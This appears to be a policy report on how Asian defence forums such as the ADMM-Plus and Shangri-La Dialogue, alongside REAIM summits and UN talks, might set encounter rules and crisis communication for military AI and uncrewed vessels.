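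ASEAN's *2018 Guidelines for Air Military Encounters* (2018) took much of their content from earlier agreements. Their list of actions a prudent pilot avoids, including simulated attacks and the use of lasers, closely follows the one in CUES. They also tell aircrew to "refrain from the use of uncivil language or unfriendly physical gestures", a phrase that appears in the US–China annex of 2015. Borrowing was sensible because neither Washington nor Beijing could easily object to wording it had already agreed to.

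ASEAN's ministers adopted the guidelines among themselves, so the eight partner countries did not have to negotiate the text. The ministers opened the guidelines to other countries' military aircraft and presented them the next day to the ADMM-Plus, where the partners agreed to them in principle. Bloomberg's *U.S., China Agree to Asia Defense Rules to Avoid Air Crashes* names the US defence secretary, James Mattis, and China's General Wei Fenghe among those who agreed. The full group could have formally adopted the guidelines in Thailand the following year, but it does not appear to have done so.

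Washington and Beijing accepted the text at a tense time. At the end of September, a Chinese destroyer had manoeuvred close to the bow of an American warship near a disputed reef, and Mattis had dropped a planned visit to Beijing. In Singapore he and Wei talked for ninety minutes. Their governments' acceptance of the text is the best evidence in the ADMM-Plus's record that the two countries can accept a text on military risk there during a quarrel. But the text was voluntary and largely familiar, and ASEAN had finished drafting it before the partners arrived.

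There is little public evidence of pilots using the guidelines. An American crew that radioed a Chinese aircraft politely in 2019 could have been following ASEAN's text, the bilateral annex or ordinary airmanship, and outside observers could not have known which.

### Crews that ignored the rules

The 2014 fighter interception came four months after the Qingdao vote, and the 2018 near-collision four years after it. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the bow of the USS Chung-Hoon. That October the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. China blames such encounters on American surveillance flights and patrols near its coast, and each side has accused the other of endangering its crews.

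Nobody outside the two militaries knows how often crews follow the code, because navies publicise dangerous encounters and seldom mention routine ones. These cases therefore don't prove that the rules are useless. Still, the Pentagon's figure makes it hard to argue that the rules had changed Chinese pilots' behaviour by 2023.

A likely reason is that most of these encounters were deliberate. The code covers ships that meet "casually or unexpectedly", but a pilot who flies within nine metres of another aircraft usually intends it as a message. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence analyst quoted by MarineLink, thought such rules could prevent only accidents caused by reckless or "somewhat overly assertive" captains in open waters.

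The two governments also disagree about the law. ASEAN limited its air guidelines to the high seas, but much of the South China Sea lies in exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from a country's coast and in which that country controls fishing and drilling. Washington treats these waters as open to foreign militaries, while Beijing objects to much of what American forces do in them. American and Chinese pilots could therefore disagree about whether the guidelines apply there, even if they all follow their governments' instructions.

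### Seventeen countries and the seabed

The newest instrument concerns underwater cables and pipelines, after ships dragging their anchors cut several in the Baltic Sea and the Taiwan Strait. Defence representatives launched the Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE) alongside the Shangri-La Dialogue on 30 May 2026. Singapore started the initiative, which has seventeen participating countries, including Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, 16 other countries launch effort to protect critical underwater infrastructure* (2026).

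Hansa's *Countries unite for better protection of maritime infrastructure* lists all 17 countries. Five belong to ASEAN (Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Brunei and the Philippines) and nine are European (Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Sweden, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania). The other three are Australia, New Zealand and Qatar. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, and neither seems to have explained why. The United States was interested in the subject, since the underwater drones that Hegseth announced with Britain and Australia that day are meant to protect such infrastructure.

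MINDEF's *Guiding Principles for Underwater Infrastructure Defence Exchanges (GUIDE)* (2026) creates no legal or financial obligation. It leaves civilian agencies and companies in the lead, while the seventeen participants offer military support, such as ships, aircraft and uncrewed underwater vessels for surveillance. They also express interest in sharing information and exchanging points of contact. The document does not cover what a navy should do when it finds another country's drone beside a cable, which is likely to happen more often as the participants deploy more drones.

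It is too early to judge the principles by their results, but they have attracted some interest. Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said in October that Germany would join the GUIDE initiative, according to EconoTimes' *Germany Will Join GUIDE Initiative to Protect Critical Undersea Infrastructure* (2026).

Six of ASEAN's eleven members did not take part in the launch. In an ASEAN body, any of them could have blocked or weakened the initiative, but at the Shangri-La Dialogue Singapore needed only the countries that were interested. This also meant that the two strongest navies in the Pacific could stay out.

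### An AI-steered vessel meets a destroyer

Suppose an uncrewed American vessel, 50 metres long, is crossing the South China Sea under software control. A Chinese destroyer appears six nautical miles away on its starboard side. They are closing at 30 knots, so they will meet in twelve minutes.

The international collision regulations of 1972 apply first, since they bind both countries and cover naval ships. When two powered vessels are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear, so the American vessel should turn. Software can learn this rule, and *An approach to establishing evaluation criteria for unmanned surface vessel manoeuvres* (Heistand and Payne, 2025) proposes using a rubric to grade steering software on such encounters, so that engineers can tell whether a new version does better than the last.

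But the regulations also require a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". Whether cameras and microphones count is disputed. A U.S. Naval Institute article argues that remotely piloted surface vessels don't comply, and that China and Iran use this argument to justify seizing them.

The next rule, CUES, says that "naval aircraft" include uncrewed ones, but its definition of "naval ships" includes warships, auxiliaries and submarines without mentioning uncrewed craft. The American vessel probably isn't a warship, because under the law of the sea a warship has a commissioned officer in command, as Ronzitti explains, and a crew under military discipline. It might count as an auxiliary, which CUES defines as any other vessel that armed forces own or control and use for government service. Lawyers have not settled whether every uncrewed craft is a "vessel", a question that Global ECCO's *Uncrewed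 and Autonomous Systems* examines for the US Navy. The 2014 memorandum is little help, since it rests on the same collision regulations and on CUES.

If both navies agree to apply the code anyway, the destroyer's officer calls the unknown vessel by radio and gives its position, course and speed. If the satellite link is working, an operator on shore can reply. If it isn't, the software may send a recorded message or nothing. When the vessel is a mile away, the destroyer's captain has two minutes left and can't tell a broken machine from a probe or an attack. Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with explosive drone boats, so the captain has good reason to fear an attack and may open fire.

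A short supplement to the code could deal with most of this. The figures below are only examples, and the navies would have to choose their own.

| Subject | Rule in CUES | What presupposes a crew | Possible supplement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | Ships give a name, hull number or call sign, and their nationality | Somebody has to answer the radio | The vessel automatically broadcasts its owner and that it is uncrewed |
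| Distance | A safe separation, which each captain judges | The captain weighs the crew's training and the other ship's intentions | The vessel turns away at two nautical miles unless an operator takes over |
| Human contact | Captains may exchange positions and intentions | The captain is on board | A staffed radio channel or telephone line to an officer who can stop the vessel |
| Recovery | A disabled ship gives six short blasts and shows two black balls or two red lights; interference with a naval ship infringes its owner's sovereignty | The crew notices the fault, signals and guards the ship | A navy that picks up a drifting vessel reports it at once and returns it within a fixed time |

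In the example, the American vessel would identify itself before the destroyer called and turn away with four minutes to spare. If it failed to turn, the Chinese captain could call an officer, who would need authority to steer or stop the vessel. This would provide human control over navigation but would not determine who decides to fire a weapon.

Each provision would have opponents. A navy that uses uncrewed vessels to follow submarines won't want those vessels to broadcast all day, though it might accept a broadcast only within a few miles of a foreign warship, whose radar has probably found the vessel already. The distance rule is easier to abuse. If an uncrewed vessel always turns away at two miles, a hostile captain can control where it goes by steering at it. Letting an operator take over would partly solve this, but not if the hostile ship is also jamming the link. CUES covers interference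 with command systems, but advises the affected ship to find the source and ask it to stop, which won't help much if the jamming is deliberate.

Civilian regulators have begun to address related problems. The International Maritime Organization's voluntary safety code for autonomous ships has covered international cargo ships since 1 July 2026, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote Control Operations*. The Coast Guard also strongly recommends that operators of uncrewed vessels notify local port authorities before starting operations, according to Maritime Professional's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels*. A navy could adopt the identification and contact procedures without agreeing to give prior notice on the high seas.

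### The glider that China took in 2016

The glider that China seized on 15 December 2016 is a real test of these provisions, although it travelled under water and was much simpler than the vessel in the example. It had finished a pre-programmed survey and was returning to the survey ship USNS Bowditch, about 50 nautical miles north-west of Subic Bay in the Philippines. Cronk reports in *Chinese Seize U.S. Navy Underwater Drone in South China Sea* that Bowditch was trying to recover it and a second glider when a Chinese submarine rescue ship sent out a small boat and took it.

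A rule on identification would have changed little. An American official told Reuters that the glider was clearly marked in English (*Chinese Navy Ship Seizes U.S. Navy Drone*, 2016), and its mother ship, Bowditch, was close by. Human contact did not help at first either. The Pentagon said Bowditch radioed to ask for the glider back, and the Chinese crew acknowledged the call but ignored the request.

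The supplement's recovery rule might have mattered, because China could still have given safety as its reason for picking up the glider but would have had to hand it back as soon as Bowditch asked. China's defence ministry said its sailors had picked up an unidentified device to keep it from endangering passing ships. In DoD News' *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Return of U.S. Navy* (2016), the Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel" that China had seized unlawfully. Under CUES, interference with a naval ship infringes its owner's sovereignty, but the code does not make clear that a glider is a naval ship.

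Such a rule would have made the breach clear within an hour or so, but it would not have stopped a crew acting on orders to take the glider. It also could not have prevented the Chinese navy from opening the glider up, since the Americans had no way to check.

The two governments resolved the dispute through ordinary diplomacy. The Pentagon announced an understanding on 17 December, and a Chinese navy vessel handed the glider to the destroyer USS Mustin a few days later, near where the crew had taken it. China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, said the case showed that the two militaries had "quite smooth communication channels", according to Lincoln Daily News' *China returns underwater drone, U.S. condemns 'unlawful' seizure*. The Pentagon said it would raise any further findings under the bilateral maritime agreement. No Asian forum had a visible part in the return, and a better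 multilateral rule would mainly have narrowed the disagreement between the two governments.

Parameswaran's *Where Is Singapore's New Underwater Naval Protocol?* examines Singapore's effort to extend CUES under water. Starting with submarines is difficult because they rely on staying hidden, and a navy will not agree to reveal their presence. Surface drones are easier because any ship nearby can see them.

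### Rules that a captain can check

CUES and the air guidelines have no inspectors, but a captain can tell whether another ship has kept its distance, answered the radio or pointed its fire-control radar. Both crews can record the encounter, and their governments can use the recordings as evidence in any later dispute. A rule about how AI-steered vessels or aircraft behave could be checked in the same way, but a promise about their software could not, because a crew that meets them can't inspect the code.

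Extending the rules to autonomous aircraft would be slightly easier than extending them to autonomous ships, because ASEAN's air guidelines already mention uncrewed aircraft in a footnote. But under the same guidelines, the aircraft's commander decides whether "his or her aircraft" is under threat, so someone would have to specify who the commander is when an aircraft flies itself.

Decision-support software is a much worse fit for these rules. If a program in a headquarters mislabels a fishing fleet as a naval militia and an officer sends a destroyer to meet it, the captain may still be polite on the radio and keep a safe distance. The crew would then be following every encounter rule while acting on the program's error. The other government could not know that software was involved unless the government that sent the destroyer told it.

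Nuclear command is even further from anything these meetings have handled. A false missile warning is not an encounter, and neither side can watch the other's officers interpret it. The navy chiefs and defence ministers who agreed the existing rules also lack the authority to decide how their presidents would respond to such a warning. The US and Chinese presidents themselves reached the agreement in Lima on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

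## Global meetings on military AI

Governments have agreed on much more text about military AI in global meetings than in Asian ones. In February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a declaration on the subject in The Hague. Three years later, neither endorsed its successor, which 35 countries signed in Spain. At the United Nations, the United States voted for a resolution on military AI in 2024 but skipped the talks on it in 2026. An Asian forum would therefore not compete with a working global process, but it could easily repeat what governments have already agreed in global meetings.

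### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which bring together governments, companies and academics. Each summit ends with a non-binding declaration. Unlike at the ADMM-Plus, one country can't veto the text, but it can decline to endorse it.

The first summit opened in The Hague on 15 February 2023, eleven days after the balloon incident, when most regular US–China military talks were still suspended. Both governments still endorsed its "Call to Action", whose signatories agreed to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions when armed forces use AI. The wording was vague, and diplomats rather than military officers led the work on it. But the ADMM-Plus record contains no comparable case of the two governments accepting the same text on military AI while most of their regular military talks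 were suspended.

Before the second summit, the organisers held regional consultations, and Singapore hosted the Asian one in early 2024. Asian governments could comment on a declaration they would later have to accept or reject, but they were advising on another country's summit and did not negotiate commitments of their own. The consultation seems to have won few endorsements in South-East Asia. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 governments that have endorsed the latest text, and only two of them, Singapore and the Philippines, are in ASEAN.

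More than 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" in Seoul in September 2024. It called for human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi Jinping accepted a narrower sentence that covered only the decision to use them. China's refusal in Seoul therefore did not mean that it rejected human control over nuclear weapons, and direct diplomacy got further with Beijing on this point than the summit did.

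The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, several months later than planned. Waldersee (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration on the day. Others joined afterwards, but Spain's list of signatories includes only five of the nineteen ADMM-Plus countries: Australia, Japan, South Korea and two ASEAN members.

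| Text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| REAIM Call to Action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Voted for | Did not vote against |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2025 | Voted against | Did not vote against |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Voted against | Abstained |
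| REAIM Pathways to Action, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Why neither power signed in Spain

The US government does not appear to have published its reasons for rejecting the declaration. Three months earlier, American diplomats had told a UN committee that they welcomed "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", according to the United States' *Explanation of vote*. REAIM is outside the UN, so Washington's objection to UN control doesn't explain the rejection. The simplest explanation is the change of administration, since the US endorsed the first two texts under Joe Biden but not the third under Donald Trump. Delegates also told Waldersee that tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements.

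China published more about its position but did not really explain its decision not to join the declaration. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the foreign ministry's arms control department, led its delegation. Li called on countries to give up the "obsession with absolute military advantage", keep weapon systems under human control and support the UN's role, according to the ministry's readout, which appears in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Li also said China would continue to build AI into its armed forces but would not join an arms race. None of this conflicts with the declaration. China's envoy had made much the same points in The Hague in 2023, when China did sign.

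Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, explained China's refusal by arguing that the declaration's principles were too vague, that it could entrench Western dominance, and that China needed room to develop its own systems. These are a journalist's reasons, but they may reflect official thinking, since the newspaper belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee. The complaint about vagueness is hard to accept, because China endorsed the 2023 text, which was vaguer. The wish for room to develop weapons fits the record better. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, similarly told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

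The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits on military AI but fear that a rival will ignore them and pull ahead. This describes limits on targeting software well. It applies much less to a hotline, because a navy can agree to report a runaway drone without giving up any of its drones.

The REAIM (2026) declaration invites governments to share information on their policies, hold table-top exercises, arrange visits and consider "crisis-communication arrangements". It also recommends directories of contacts and common understandings of what military AI systems do. The ADMM-Plus cyber group's directory and glossary could serve as models for both.

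Most of the 45 endorsers have little reason to fear a surprise attack from one another. Pakistan is among them but its rival India is not, and a crisis line between the two is of limited use if only Pakistan has agreed to consider it.

The future of the summits is also uncertain. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) points out that the governments left out three of the five main recommendations from REAIM's own expert commission: a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. The summit also ended without any indication of whether there would be another in 2027.

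### Votes at the United Nations

The Netherlands and South Korea also took the subject to the UN General Assembly, whose resolutions do not bind governments. In 2024, the United States supported their first resolution on military AI, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. The second, in 2025, called for three days of informal talks the following year. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against it, along with Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. China did not vote against it. The full Assembly passed the resolution by 167 votes to five.

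The American delegation said the Trump administration would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". The resolution called for only three days of talks, but the delegation feared it could lead to a global regime with authority over American "warfighters". An ASEAN-led forum should worry Washington less, because it has no power to create such a regime and the United States could block any joint text.

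In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on AI in nuclear command, which demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The vote was 118 in favour and nine against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against. RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained. China was not one of the nine opponents, so it abstained.

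These votes are consistent with the Lima commitment, because the resolution is broader and covers whole systems, including the communications on which a decision depends. But they suggest that neither government wants an outside body to extend the commitment to those systems. The two governments would probably not support an attempt by an Asian forum either.

On 30 October 2026, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a third resolution on military AI with 171 votes in favour. According to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The UN has 193 members, so the United States could have voted against it again despite the large majority.

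### Three days in Geneva

The informal talks took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend. The US defence secretary spoke at the Shangri-La Dialogue sixteen days before the talks opened.

Participants nevertheless discussed American practice. Experts described Maven, the software that helped US forces identify targets in Iran, and systems that recommend courses of action to commanders. Many participants feared that faster decisions would leave less time for human judgement and lead to unintended escalation. The Pakistani general Nauman Zakria had made the same argument in Singapore two weeks earlier. The Geneva discussion was therefore not obviously less practical than the one at the defence conference, but the United States, which has the most recent experience of using these systems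 in a large war, was absent.

Participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges. They did not agree on any, and Russia's representative opposed any binding measure. Most agreed that further consultations would be useful.

The organisers deliberately kept their ambitions low. During the drafting in 2025, someone suggested a series of webinars, and several delegations wanted assurances that the talks would not prejudge their future positions. The organisers settled on the term "exchanges", which was broad enough to worry few people, and required only a factual summary at the end. Even this did not win over the United States or Russia, which suggests that a modest format is not enough to attract a great power that objects to the institution hosting the meeting.

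### Autonomous weapons and the word "negotiate"

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The United States and China do accept common texts there. In 2019 the parties agreed by consensus on eleven guiding principles, including that accountability for using weapons cannot pass to machines. ASEAN's ministers used very similar words in Penang in 2025. If the ADMM-Plus adopted a sentence on accountability, the United States and China would therefore be repeating a principle they had already accepted and extending it from autonomous weapons to military AI in general.

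In September 2026, an expert group under the convention agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The day before, Le Poidevin (2026) had reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that the US and Russia might prevent any agreement. Officers in an ADMM-Plus group could use the definition in a glossary rather than spend years negotiating their own.

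The next step was a conference in Geneva that November, where seven countries, including Brazil and New Zealand, wanted to start treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the successive drafts are informative whether or not one supports a treaty. At about two in the morning on 21 November, delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions.

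The parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising a Guardian report, says more than 100 states had been pushing for a new law.

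Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text and does not accuse China, but this does not mean China is enthusiastic. In a 2022 working paper, China said the "unacceptable" weapons it might ban are, among other things, impossible to stop once they have started. Few armed forces would want such a weapon, so a ban would restrict China very little. In May, a Chinese general in Singapore called for a binding agreement "when conditions are ripe", which was consistent with this approach.

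Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons would probably not cover a program that recommends targets to an officer, or an unarmed survey vessel that steers itself into a destroyer's path.

### The argument for defence conferences

In *The UN's (In)formal Exchanges on Military AI* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Cheyenne Ong, an analyst at Singapore's defence ministry writing in a personal capacity, argues that defence conferences may succeed where the UN does not. UN diplomats treat military AI as a disarmament issue, alongside biological and chemical weapons, and disarmament diplomats are used to imposing restrictions. But AI has many uses and defence ministries want to adopt it quickly, so they are unlikely to be enthusiastic about a discussion that begins with what they must give up.

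Ong argues that officials at a defence conference would begin with practical cooperation, such as testing and evaluating systems, and expand it if it went well. "Like-minded" defence ministries would know what resources each could commit and could set their own pace. Ong's example is GUIDE, a seabed infrastructure initiative that went from conversations at the 2025 Shangri-La Dialogue to a set of principles a year later.

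Ong is right that talks on military AI need defence officials as well as diplomats and lawyers. In A Coruña, for example, a foreign ministry official led China's delegation. The United States rejects UN talks but says it welcomes engagement elsewhere, which also supports the argument.

A group of "like-minded" ministries can agree quickly because its members trust each other, but for the same reason they are unlikely to mistake each other's drones for an attack. The United States and China are the countries that need to avoid such a mistake, and they are not like-minded. Neither has joined GUIDE, for example.

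Cooperation on testing and evaluation, Ong's example, is also much harder between rivals. If Australia shares test results with Singapore, both may end up with safer systems. If the US Navy told the Chinese navy when American target-recognition software fails, the Chinese navy would learn how to fool it. Rivals could still compare general testing procedures, but they would have to leave out most of what makes such cooperation valuable to friendly countries.

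The REAIM summit in Spain is another difficulty for the argument that talks should cover the uses of military AI before its limits. The summit's 2026 declaration opens with benefits, including better protection of civilians and better-informed decisions, and nobody there proposed a ban. Discussing uses first may be necessary to keep defence ministries interested, but it was not enough to get the United States or China to sign the declaration.

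The argument can still hold despite these objections if it drops the like-minded group and keeps the practical starting point. The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea began with a problem that every navy had, and navies could agree on radio channels without trusting each other. An equivalent for AI would begin with shared problems such as a lost data link or a drifting vessel, and leave testing to friendly states.

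### How the venues compare

| Venue | Who attends | Who speaks for the armed forces | How long the work lasts | Resulting text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM | 85 countries in 2026, with companies and academics | Defence ministers from some countries, diplomats from others | Two-day summits in 2023, 2024 and 2026; no fourth announced in Spain | Voluntary declaration for those who endorse it |
| UN talks on military AI | Any UN member; the United States stayed away in 2026 | Mostly diplomats | Three days in 2026, with a "structured dialogue" planned | Factual summary |
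| Autonomous weapons talks | 128 treaty parties | Mostly diplomats and lawyers | Since 2014, now extended to 2028 | Consensus text of undecided legal status |
| Shangri-La Dialogue | Ministers, officers and scholars whom the IISS invites | Ministers and serving officers; scholars for China since 2025 | One weekend a year | None from the Dialogue itself |
| ADMM-Plus working groups | Nineteen governments, including both powers | Defence officials | Three-year cycles | Exercises, glossaries and directories; ministers' statements need consensus |

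The ADMM-Plus working groups do best on the two middle columns because they have defence officials from both countries and enough time to test a procedure, find its faults and try again. They do worse on text, since a single government can block a joint statement, as Russia did with the word "negotiate" in Geneva. That risk matters less for an exercise or a list of telephone numbers.

An ASEAN-led forum might also suit the stated preferences of the United States and China. The United States wants to discuss military AI outside the UN, while China wants broad participation and distrusts frameworks it considers Western. ASEAN convenes the ADMM-Plus outside the UN, and both governments say they support ASEAN's central role. But the forum can't give the UN the role China wants, and the two governments' stated preferences may partly be excuses. China did not send its minister to Cebu, and the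 United States declined to sign in A Coruña although that summit met its stated condition.

Another declaration of principles would mostly repeat existing ones. Governments have already affirmed, in REAIM's texts and in Penang, that international law applies to military AI and that people remain responsible for it. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, report that AI was on the agendas of forums inside and outside the UN in 2025. Small defence ministries have few people to send to all of these forums. A general seminar on the risks of military AI would also repeat what experts told governments in Geneva.

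Repeating the REAIM declaration's commitments in the ADMM-Plus would have some value for the nine ASEAN members that have not endorsed the declaration. They include Vietnam, Malaysia and Indonesia, whose waters are among the most likely places for American and Chinese drones to meet. These governments may never endorse a declaration from a European summit, but they already take part in the ADMM-Plus.

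An Asian forum could work out details that a meeting of 85 or 193 countries can't. REAIM's signatories agreed to consider crisis communication without saying who would call whom. The forum's nineteen defence ministries could name the duty officers for the South China Sea, agree on what a caller should report about a drone that has stopped responding, and test the arrangement in a call with an American and a Chinese officer. They could do this without first agreeing on what an autonomous weapon is or whether the world needs a treaty on it.

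## What the forums could host in 2027

Singapore took over the ADMM and the ADMM-Plus from the Philippines on 29 October 2026 and will chair both through 2027. The Shangri-La Dialogue also meets in Singapore, so its small defence ministry will receive American and Chinese delegations at least twice that year. Singapore has announced no plan for military AI. Its best opportunity is probably a table-top exercise about an uncrewed vessel that has stopped responding to its operators' commands, followed by a short voluntary rule. Nuclear command and the workings of real weapons should stay in bilateral talks.

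### What a chair can and cannot do

The chair sets the dates, sends the invitations, prepares the first drafts and steers the agenda. But under ASEAN's 2021 rules, even an ad hoc activity held in the ADMM-Plus's name needs approval through senior officials, so Singapore's defence minister, Chan Chun Sing, can't add a special session on AI on his own authority. He may invite guests from outside the nineteen countries only to ceremonies, meals and similar events. Germany, which ASEAN's ministers have accepted as an observer of working-group activities, therefore couldn't join the ministers' debate.

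The chair's most useful power may be its control over timing. Singapore could send all its invitations in January to avoid another quarrel over late notice like the one before the Cebu meeting. But it could not make China's defence minister, Dong Jun, attend, or make any of the other eighteen governments accept a sentence of text.

Singapore has even less formal control over the Shangri-La Dialogue, but Chan can raise whatever he likes at the ministers' closed lunch.

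### Singapore's stated plans

At a meeting in February 2025, Chan's predecessor, Ng Eng Hen, named AI and undersea infrastructure as fields in which the ADMM and ADMM-Plus should collaborate to stay relevant, according to *Singapore Affirms Commitment to Regional Cooperation in Addressing Artificial Intelligence* (Singapore Ministry of Defence, 2025). Singapore and Thailand submitted a discussion paper on undersea infrastructure at that meeting, and fifteen months later Singapore launched the GUIDE principles. The ministers issued their Penang statement on AI, but Singapore does not appear to have followed it with its own paper.

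At the handover in Cebu, Chan called for "an overlapping network of bilateral and plurilateral ties", AsiaOne reports. A plurilateral arrangement is one among a few willing countries, like GUIDE. In its answers to Cepeda (2026), in *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, Chan's ministry says it "looks forward to facilitating" the framework that Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, proposed in Cebu. Neither Chan's reported remarks nor the ministry's answers mention AI.

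Singapore's civilian ministers have been more specific about AI. Josephine Teo, the digital minister, wants more small firms to use it, with shared tools and easier cross-border data flows (Baharudin, *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, 2026). The prime minister, Lawrence Wong, chose a single ASEAN market and closer energy and digital links as themes for the year (CNA, *Singapore to push for single ASEAN market, closer energy and digital links*, 2026). The foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, came closest to the military problem when he warned of the risks of increasingly autonomous AI agents, but he was speaking at a summit of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank (CNA, *Singapore to push for deeper ASEAN integration, wider partnerships as bloc chair*, 2026).

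Officials would therefore have to fit military AI around other work, above all Hegseth's framework. Gregory Poling, an American analyst whom Cepeda interviewed, expects the framework to combine existing programmes of training, arms sales and capacity building. Negotiating that among eleven governments could easily take the whole year.

### Five formats

| Format | Who must attend | What must be agreed beforehand | What could be said | What would count as success |
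|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministers' sideline meeting | The US and Chinese defence ministers | AI as an agenda item, with Beijing's approval of any wording | Which military operations need a person's decision | The same sentence on AI in both readouts |
| Closed ADMM-Plus discussion | All nineteen delegations | One question, and no joint text | Which accidents each country fears | A chair's summary that gives officials one task |
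| Experts' group on AI, or an AI task for the cyber group | Officers and specialists from both powers | Co-chairs and objectives | What each military means by its terms | A glossary, and both powers at the next meeting |
| Table-top exercise | Officers who would handle a real incident | A fictional case, and a promise not to attribute remarks | How each player would read and report a malfunction | An agreed list of facts for the first call |
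| Voluntary rule for uncrewed systems | ASEAN's members, then the eight partners | A text that all eleven members accept | What a vessel should do near foreign ships | Acceptance by both powers, then recorded use at sea |

A sideline meeting is the easiest of these to arrange and the most likely to be cancelled. It is also the only one where the head of the Pentagon could speak privately for American forces and hear directly from a Chinese minister. An obvious subject is the pledge Scott Bessent reported from Shenzhen, that no "major" military operation should begin without human involvement. If both defence ministries published that pledge and explained what "major" covers, it would become a shared commitment, where now there is only one American's account.

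Dong could not do this without prior approval. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution in Washington, says in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that official AI talks need a "green light from the top in China". If the approval doesn't come in time, the ministers could still ask their officials to discuss AI at the next Defence Policy Coordination Talks. Singapore can offer a room and otherwise not get involved.

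A closed discussion among all nineteen countries requires less courage but may also produce less. If each delegation speaks for five minutes, 95 minutes pass before anyone can reply. Chan Chun Sing could improve the discussion by circulating a single question weeks ahead, asking who in each ministry would answer if another navy reported that one of the ministry's drones was out of control. Some ministers would need that time to find out. China could answer even if it sent another embassy attaché, who would only have to read out a name or an office. Chan could then record in his own summary that ministers had asked officials to compile the answers.

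### When the working groups change hands

The current cycle of the experts' working groups runs from 2024 to 2027, so new co-chairs should take over during Singapore's year or soon after it, though no exact date appears to be public. According to Aviation Defence Universe's *Meeting of 16th ADMM-Plus EWG on Counter-Terrorism*, the co-chairs set a group's objectives at the start of its cycle. A government that wants AI among those objectives should therefore talk to the likely co-chairs now.

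The counter-terrorism group shows how slowly the work then moves. The Statesman's *ADMM-Plus on counter-terrorism strategy concludes in New Delhi* reports that India and Malaysia took over the group from Russia and Myanmar. In March 2025 they presented a work plan that scheduled a table-top exercise in Malaysia for 2026 and a field exercise in India for 2027. On the same timetable, a group that began work on AI in 2027 would hold its table-top exercise in 2029.

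A new AI group would probably take even longer. ASEAN's ministers adopted a concept paper before setting up the groups on mine clearance and cyber security, according to the list on the ADMM's website. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, they approved the cyber paper in May 2016, and the Philippines and New Zealand were to co-chair the group from 2017. In 2017 the ministers adopted a paper on "streamlining" the groups, which suggests they may not welcome an eighth group.

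It would be quicker to give the cyber group an AI task, which the Penang statement already encourages. That group is a good place to define terms, but its specialists are less suited to deciding what a ship should do when a drone approaches, so that question should go to the maritime security group.

The choice of co-chairs matters too. Australia and New Zealand boycotted the counter-terrorism group's July 2022 meeting in Moscow, when Russia and Myanmar were co-chairs. But the United States and China both sent delegations to the group's March 2025 meeting in New Delhi, according to ThePrint, even though China and India have a disputed border. South Korea helped found the REAIM summits and would bring expertise to work on AI, but Beijing may object to a US ally as co-chair. The United States and China could not co-chair a group together, because each group has only one co-chair from a partner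 country.

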